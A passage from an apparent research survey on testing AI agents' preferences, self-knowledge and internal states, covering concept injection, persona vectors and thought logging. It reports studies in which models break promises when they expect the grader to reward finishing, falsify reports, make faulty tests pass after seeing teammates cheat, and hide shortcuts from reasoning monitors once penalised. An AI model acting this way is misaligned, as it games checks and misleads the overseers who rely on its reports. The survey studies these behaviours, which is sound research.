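R is the share of outputs with a feature f, here single quotation marks. G is the grader, D is the opposing party, and the subscripts show each party's preference. If the first copy used single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model indifferent to both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that served users would have a negative gap.

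Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but cannot rule out that something in the documents also pushed it that way. A constant bias of that kind would make a single measurement of the gap unreliable, but would matter less for changes in the gap over time, which are their main result.

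They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

The team then ran a scenario about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

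| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it expected the grader to reward. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would still have thought the late checkpoint more honest. The model showed the same pattern in a scenario where it could falsify regulatory reports.

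This is closer to a test of psychological structure than measuring how often a behaviour occurs in a scenario, because it identifies something that the good behaviour depends on. It still cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evaluator must also be able to train the model, which most outsiders cannot do. Since o3 is an old model, the finding is better evidence about what this kind of training can do than about current products.

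### One accepted cheat

Scenario tests usually examine one agent alone, but agents increasingly work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what difference teamwork makes. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests for checking their code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

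When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The presence of teammates does not explain the whole difference. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 without it. The 7% result was therefore sensitive to the wording of the instructions, even without teammates.

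A cleaner comparison varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 looks at least as well behaved as Terra when no cheat is visible, but it is clearly worse when one is. An evaluator who tested both models only without a visible cheat could recommend the wrong one for a team. These rows come close to what Voudouris and colleagues want from a measure of propensity, since they show how behaviour changes with a cue.

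Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test every time, though this result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of companies may depend on the setting.

It is less clear why the agents copied. They seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A single cheating rate therefore reflects both an agent's respect for what the group allows and its readiness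 to use a method that works.

The habit also seemed to depend largely on the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent with the same weights took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

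All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often teams of agents start cheating in ordinary work. They do show that an agent's record when working alone may not predict what it does after seeing other agents' work. For the accounts agent, a sensible test would include a few invoices that another agent had approved improperly.

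### Ratings of style and of effects on users

Some tests described as psychological measure how a model talks. AA-PersonalityBench, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rates models' style. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 5 includes similar scores for warmth, humour and being a "wet blanket" (discouraging users or moralising at them). Sonnet 5 was no warmer than Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more of a wet blanket, and internal testers found it cooler in personal conversations. It was also less sycophantic, and Anthropic suspects that this is linked to its cooler manner. If so, someone who chose a model for its warmth might also get more flattery.

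We can't tell from a style rating what an agent does when it has something to hide or gain. For example, an agent that handles accounts may conceal a lost payment or report it at once, whether its style is cheerful or curt.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a platform led by the MIT Media Lab that assesses whether models support or undermine human flourishing. It has 809 metrics, each for a behaviour judged good or bad for users by experts or in earlier research. For example, helping a student reason toward a solution counts as good. The team ran six simulated conversations per metric with each of ten models, 48,540 in total, and had a language model judge them. In a sample that experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the language model in 83.3% of cases.

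The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on supporting people's learning and skills. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm, but only 15.9 for being helpful. An overall average would not show these differences, and the rankings changed with the users' age and the weight given to each metric.

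ImpactBench measures how models behave towards simulated users. It does not check whether a real student learned less, so it relies on other research for the claim that the behaviour helps or harms people. It also does not show why a model behaves as it does. A model that hands a student the finished essay may be trying to please, following the request literally or failing to notice that the student wanted to learn, and each of these would lead to different behaviour in the accounts department.

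## Testing whether a model's account of itself is accurate

If the accounts agent could accurately report whether it can handle a job and why it paid a bill, its owner could avoid a lot of testing by asking it. These two kinds of report require different abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. It may correctly identify which jobs it tends to get wrong but have no access to the internal processes behind its decisions, just as a driver can know that she parks badly without knowing how her brain judges distance. Evaluators can check what the agent reports about its performance against its results, but to check its explanations of its decisions, they usually have to intervene in the network.

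### Predicting its own success

Suppose the accounts agent estimates its chance of success before each of ten jobs. It gives 90% for five of them and completes three, then gives 60% for the other five and completes one. A calibrated agent with those estimates would have completed seven or eight of the ten, and this one completed four. The Brier score measures the error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

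Here p is the stated probability of success on a job, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At 90%, each success adds 0.01 to the sum and each failure adds 0.81. At 60%, a success adds 0.16 and a failure adds 0.36. The agent's score is 3.25/10, or 0.325. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than this agent did. The owner therefore should not treat the agent's percentages as probabilities, but can still use them to help choose jobs, because the agent succeeded more often on the jobs it was surer of. Its AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

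A recent test on research mathematics gave almost the same result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They dropped eight that had already been solved and five with faulty statements. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine. The Brier score was 0.351 and the AUROC 0.714. The model had often found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and mistaken that for most of a proof.

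The model's ranking still had some predictive value. It solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7.1% of the rest. But with only nine successes, the AUROC is only about two standard errors above chance. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might solve more of the problems.

Agents are overconfident about ordinary tasks too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after each task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Advance estimates are also the most useful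 to an owner, because they let an agent decline a task before a failure does any harm. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) notes that failed actions can expose an agent that somebody is misusing, so an agent that foresees its failures is more dangerous when misused.

### Knowing itself or knowing AI

An agent may forecast its own performance well without any self-knowledge, because an agent that has read a lot about AI can guess which jobs AI agents in general fail at. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for this with nine sets of tests, including tests of sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model showed a behavior under different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. In the sycophancy test, for example, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each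 exam subject when a user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions worked just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. Asking models about "you" mainly made their predictions more flattering, as they put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent.

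A test like this can find self-knowledge only where behavior varies in ways specific to each model. On the capability tests, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, while on tests of whether agents stick to a policy, the share was as high as 97%. Self-predictions on the two policy tests were weak, at 0.11 and 0.22, but better than answers to the question about agents in general, at −0.09 and 0.02. This is a small hint of self-knowledge that does not show in the overall averages, and it may be due to chance. The models saw only the opening of each policy task, so they may also have had trouble forecasting a long interaction.

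The conjecture results could have the same explanation. A rough sense of which problems suit current AI would produce a useful ranking without knowledge of any particular model.

### Four criteria for introspection

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing your own mental states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or your words.

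Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that introspection requires only a relevant causal connection between a model's state and its report of that state. They accept as introspection a case in which a model wrote a sentence and then worked out whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. But an outsider could infer the temperature from the same sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, later work by Song and others found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

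Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asks for more. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but ungrounded.
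- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that notices from its own replies that it keeps mentioning the sea does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about its state before or while reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the network so that it tends to produce the word "love". It may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything.

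### Planting a thought

To test for grounding, an experimenter has to control the internal state, and Lindsey does this with concept injection. He first finds the activation pattern for a concept. He prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records its activations just before it answers, and subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread.

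He then begins a conversation unrelated to bread. He tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the bread pattern to its activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. He does not change the text of the question.

Control runs use the same conversation without the injection. Another model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before first mentioning the concept. If the mention came first, the report might be based only on the word in the model's own reply.

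At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 control runs, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could take over its answer. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

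The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of runs without an injection and 42% of runs with one. Only two of the 50 answers from runs with an injection suggested introspection.

Lindsey also ran an experiment without asking the model about injections. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were the model's own reply, though it made no sense there. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the bread pattern into the activations that preceded the reply, the model described the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model had apparently compared the reply with a trace of its earlier state.

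### From detection to mechanism

Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and outsiders cannot examine its activations, so most follow-up work uses open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models and found higher detection rates than Lindsey had.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026) removed a possible shortcut from tests of whether a model can detect an injected concept. The researchers injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was storing its internal values for the words of the first exchange, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so the model could not infer the answer from the text, and the injection was no longer active while it replied.

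At first the model seemed not to detect injections, which raised its probability of answering yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The signal was clearer inside the network. When the researchers converted the later layers' activations into word probabilities, "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, before the last two or three layers suppressed it.

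The prompt had large and strange effects. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text worked better than the explanatory document. In Llama 3.3 70B, that document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below chance. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could easily conclude that a model lacked the ability.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) traced what produces a model's answer about whether there was an injection, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some patterns of activation, called gates, push the model towards its default answer of no. Others, called evidence carriers, respond to an injection by suppressing the gates, which allows a yes. The ability to detect injections appeared only in the later stages of training. Before then, the model reported injections about as often when there was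 none (42.3%) as when there was one (39.5% to 41.7%). In another open model, OLMo, false alarms fell to about zero after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Training had also made Gemma less likely to report what it detected. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations linked to refusing requests, its detection rate rose about sixfold, with a modest increase in false alarms. In signal detection theory, this means that much of its earlier failure to report came from a strict criterion, or a high threshold for reporting a detection.

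*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) looked for the individual components responsible for a model's report. The researchers showed three small models a text with ten labelled positions and injected a concept at one position or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and the researchers scored only the start of the answer, so they needed no grader.

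The researchers traced the model's answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier in the text. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model named a position at all, and one or two "router heads" influenced which one. The researchers showed this by transplanting the heads' outputs between runs. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location.

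| Study | Model and condition | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, must also name the concept | about 20% | 0 of 100 runs |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, best layer, coherent answers only | 53.9% | 0 of 30 runs |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer, coherent answers only | 31.7% | 0 of 50 runs |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
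| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, must name the position | 66% | 12% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, must name the position | 44% | 37% |

### A push towards yes

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that this explained all the apparent success at yes-or-no detection in the models they studied. In a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), they acknowledge that larger models may not have the problem.

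To check whether injected patterns made a model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, answers to clear factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions that often catch people out, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Injection may therefore have more effect where a model is unsure.

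Macar and colleagues offer evidence against the objection that injecting a concept merely pushes the model towards saying yes. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered a report. A single push towards yes cannot explain that, because reversing it would push towards no. A general bias towards yes also would not help a model pick the right one of ten positions.

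Lederman and Mahowald ran a harder control that kept the wording of the experiment, including the warning that half the trials were real, but changed the claim. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its detection rate at that setting, so suggestibility does not explain all of the detections, but it probably explains some of them. The zeros in the table cannot rule this out, because the bias appears only when there is an injection.

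### An alarm without content

Qwen often detected an injection without identifying the injected concept. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones came later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model replied, it detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept far less. They conclude that the model registers an anomaly and then guesses, and that continuing the injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is going on in their minds and make up the rest.

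Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Long after the injection had ended, readings from a late layer identified some of the nine listed concepts very well (programming 99.9% of the time, death 89%), but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist and affect the choice without the model recognising it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the alarm concerns internal states. They added trials with no injection but an odd prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B often labelled these as injections. Given a choice between a tampered prompt, a tampered network and no tampering, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues think that real introspection needs a second process that takes the first as its input, and that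 behaviour alone can never establish that one exists. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside the network is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "introspection", but there is also a practical problem, since an owner whose agent reports that something is off would still not know whether to check the prompt or the network.

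Even locating an injection may be easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations at the end of the prompt. In an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, where chance is 11.1%. Early in training, it reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. It had learned to report information that was already easy to read from its activations, which is far short of inspecting its own reasoning.

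### Reports that bypass the state

Training that makes the accounts agent take more risks may separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker. The description would be true, but the agent would keep giving it even if it lost its appetite for risk. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It affects any experiment in which the intervention can produce a correct report that doesn't depend on the state it describes.

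Naming an injected concept is an obvious case, because injecting the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Morris and Plunkett thought at first that the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem, since a pattern for bread is unrelated to the idea of being injected. A commenter on their post, Derek, objected by imagining a playwright who wins a bet if he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. The patient on stage has to answer yes, he sees something, before he can mention an aardvark. A model that has been made more likely to talk about bread might likewise answer yes because that lets it mention bread next. Morris and Plunkett added a note conceding that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

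Lindsey then changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected no injection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues also found moderate detection, with no false alarms, when they told the model it would be penalized for mentioning any concept. A tendency to talk about the injected concept is even less likely to explain correct answers on the ten-position task, because a tendency to talk about bread would not favor position 6 over position 3.

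### A twin that does as well

Injected patterns are artificial, but owners would want to ask about states that arise in normal use. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested one such state, knowledge of grammar, in 21 open models. The researchers measured each model's knowledge directly from the probabilities it gave to sentences, then compared this with its answers to questions such as which of two sentences is better English.

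If a model draws on its own knowledge when it answers, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one with the same design that started training from different random weights. The models tested did not show this advantage. They understood the questions and mostly answered correctly, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, and no more than expected from their similarity to the other model.

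An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite, that models predict their own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the second model differed in many other ways, any of which could have made it the worse predictor. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict their own behaviour, so their result does not show that models can do this without such training.

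The grammar result and the injection results can both be right, just as a person can notice a sudden dizzy spell but be unable to state the rules of grammar she follows. But the state Song and colleagues tested is much more like the ones an owner would ask about.

### Self-model and experience

A positive injection result shows that some information about a network's current processing reaches the model's reports by an internal route. This information is a limited part of a self-model. It mostly indicates that something is unusual, and sometimes where. The injection experiments did not test whether models that detect more injections also predict their own success better, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

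The result also does not make other self-reports trustworthy. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that details like this may be made up. The same caution applies to the calm answers models give in welfare interviews, which nobody has tested in this way.

Whether any of this bears on experience depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Some philosophers think that a state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it. Lederman and Mahowald note that, on this view, introspective access could be enough for experience, but they take no position on whether what they found is the right kind of access. On other theories, a report of an internal state is not evidence of experience, since a car's fuel gauge also indicates an internal state.

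*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that injecting patterns for pain into models changed their behavior. Researchers could decode the patterns at the point where an answer forms, and could train a model to name them without error. Without that training, the models reported pain no more than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A pattern can represent pain without being painful, but if an agent were in pain, its failure to report it would be poor evidence that it was not.

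## Reading psychological structure from internal activity

An evaluator who doesn't trust what an agent reports about itself can examine its activations. With the accounts agent, this might mean finding a pattern that appears when the agent works carelessly, then watching for that pattern while it pays invoices. The pattern might appear before the agent makes a mistake, or while the agent is calling itself careful. But researchers first have to establish what the pattern means, and they mostly do so by relating it to behaviour.

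### Finding a direction for a trait

The example here is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and demonstrated on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up). *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits.

The researchers start from a plain description of the trait and write some system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it. They then collect the model's answers to questions under both kinds of prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies how persona vectors affect the writing and grading of short answers, uses five versions of each prompt. Following Chen and colleagues, it keeps an answer only if a second model scores it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.

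At one layer of the network, often near the middle, the researchers average the activations over the words of each answer. They then average over all the answers of each kind and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, D⁻ is the set of answers that do not, and h(x) is the list of average activations for answer x. The difference, v, is the persona vector.

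A real layer has thousands of activations, but this example uses three. Suppose the accounts agent's activations average (3, 1, 0) in careless answers and (1, 1, 2) in careful ones. Subtracting the careful average from the careless one gives the vector for carelessness, (2, 0, −2). Its second entry is zero because the second activation has the same average in both sets.

To monitor the agent, the evaluator multiplies each activation in a new answer by the matching number in the vector and adds up the products to get a projection. The average projection is 6 for the careless answers and −2 for the careful ones. A new answer with activations (2.5, 4, 0.5) has a projection of 4, so it looks more like the careless ones.

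A high score shows only a resemblance. Researchers test whether the direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, as in concept injection. A judge model then rates how strongly the new answers show the trait. Subtracting the vector should weaken the trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using this to suppress traits that a model picked up by accident during fine-tuning.

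### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues used steering to classify traits in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if its score started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was intractable if its score started below 70 and steering barely changed it, or if the method produced no usable vector.

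| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
| General (19) | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 4 intractable, 1 with no vector |
| Teaching (8) | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
| Agentic (9) | 9 natural | 9 natural |

A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable. Those seven included all six natural traits, such as empathy and epistemic humility. Steering most affected traits the models do not show by default, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

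The map also shows that four general traits were intractable in gpt-oss, while none were in Qwen. Since Qwen had only three natural general traits, at least one of the four must have started below 70 in both models but been easy to amplify only in Qwen. Comparing the models' unsteered scores would not reveal this difference.

All nine agentic traits, including "ethical" and "resourceful", were natural in both models. This result is weaker than it looks because the models were answering questions about how they would proceed, so a well-described plan was enough for a high score. gpt-oss-20b also judged all the answers, including its own. Its ratings followed similar trends to those of GPT-4.1-mini, which Chen and colleagues had checked against human ratings, but Zeng and colleagues compared the two judges on only three traits.

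The standard method produced no vector for "evil" because gpt-oss refused to write any examples when that word appeared in the system prompt, which left nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which then showed the trait, though some refusals remained in its written reasoning. Failing to find a vector with the standard method is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks one.

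It can also be unclear what a vector measures. The contrasting answers come from prompts, so the vector may partly represent acting out a trait on request. Hunter and colleagues found that prompts and fine-tuning have only partly similar side effects, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Related traits can overlap too. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which steering directions for the Big Five were not independent, so pushing a model towards extraversion may also change its agreeableness. It also cites Frising and Balcells, who found that Big Five directions detected traits well but were less effective at changing them.

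*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) offers a useful way to check a vector. It records the projection onto the vector, a judge's rating of the trait in the model's text, and the model's choices, such as how many dollars it shares with another player. An evaluator can then see whether a vector for altruism tracks generous decisions or only generous language.

Researchers are also looking for states as well as traits. In 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts that examines what lies behind models' emotion-like behaviour. Another Anthropic study that year reports an internal workspace that holds thoughts that don't appear in the output. This study introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at intermediate layers using derivatives, which measure how small changes in activations affect later processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates*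 that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. As with the patterns for pain, finding a concept of fear in a network would not show that the network is afraid.

### A log of beliefs and goals

To explain why the agent paid a particular invoice, the owner usually needs to know what it believed and what goal it had, which even a perfect reading of its carelessness would not reveal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for research that explains AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be.

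An evaluator can find the right concepts in an agent's activations without knowing how the agent combines them or what attitude it takes toward the combination. If "pay" and "forged invoice" are both active, the agent may be representing that it should pay the forged invoice or that it shouldn't. Even if the evaluator can tell which, the agent might believe that forged invoices get paid, want them to be paid, or only be supposing that they are in order to reason about fraud.

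Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a system that takes the computational facts about an AI and lists its attitudes over time. An entry for the accounts agent might read:

- Goal: pay every valid invoice by Friday.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): this invoice is a duplicate.
- Goal: check with the supplier before paying.
- Action: email the supplier.

A fuller log would also link each attitude to the reasons for it and the mechanism behind it. No log could be complete, because an agent that believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time, which are encoded in the activations, while inactive beliefs are encoded in the weights.

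Deciding what an internal state represents requires a theory of representation. Many such theories rely on information (what the state correlates with), use (what it causes), or both. Persona vectors have some support of both kinds, since contrasting answers shows a correlation and steering tests what the vectors cause. Chalmers examines several existing methods and finds that none comes close to producing a full log of a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires.

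One method is causal tracing. Researchers gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". They restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restoration brought "Paris" back. They then edited the layer they had identified so that the model's output placed the tower in Rome, and the output included advice to fly there to see it. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

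Probes like the one for Othello-GPT have a different problem, because researchers must already know whether a proposition is true to train a probe for it. That is easy for a board game but hard for most of what an agent deals with. Feng and colleagues made probes more flexible by detecting names and countries separately, then detecting which name the network had bound to which country. Their method can output "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for that sentence, but it still covers only the kinds of fact that the researchers chose. It also isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals without some independent way of knowing what the goals are.

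Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express a model's activations using a few active units out of a very large number, and researchers don't need to give them a list of facts in advance. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of the interpretable units correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers would still have to work out how these concepts combine into propositions and which attitude the model takes to those propositions.

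Chalmers also discusses a limit that better tools might not remove. On many theories, what a state refers to depends partly on the system's surroundings. If so, activations alone could not show which company the agent's "supplier" is, and the log would also have to include facts about the agent's history and environment. He suggests that a description such as "the firm that sent this invoice" would often be enough.

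### Written reasoning as a substitute

Many models already produce something like a thought log when they write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning is in sentences and often mentions goals and probabilities. However, Chalmers notes that it can misstate why a model gave its answer and is likely to leave out important attitudes.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its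 models write in their reasoning.

Models may also need to write less down as they become more capable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the accounts agent writes that it is about to skip a check, its owner should take that seriously, but the absence of such a sentence is becoming weaker evidence that the agent will do the check.

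### Translating activations into text

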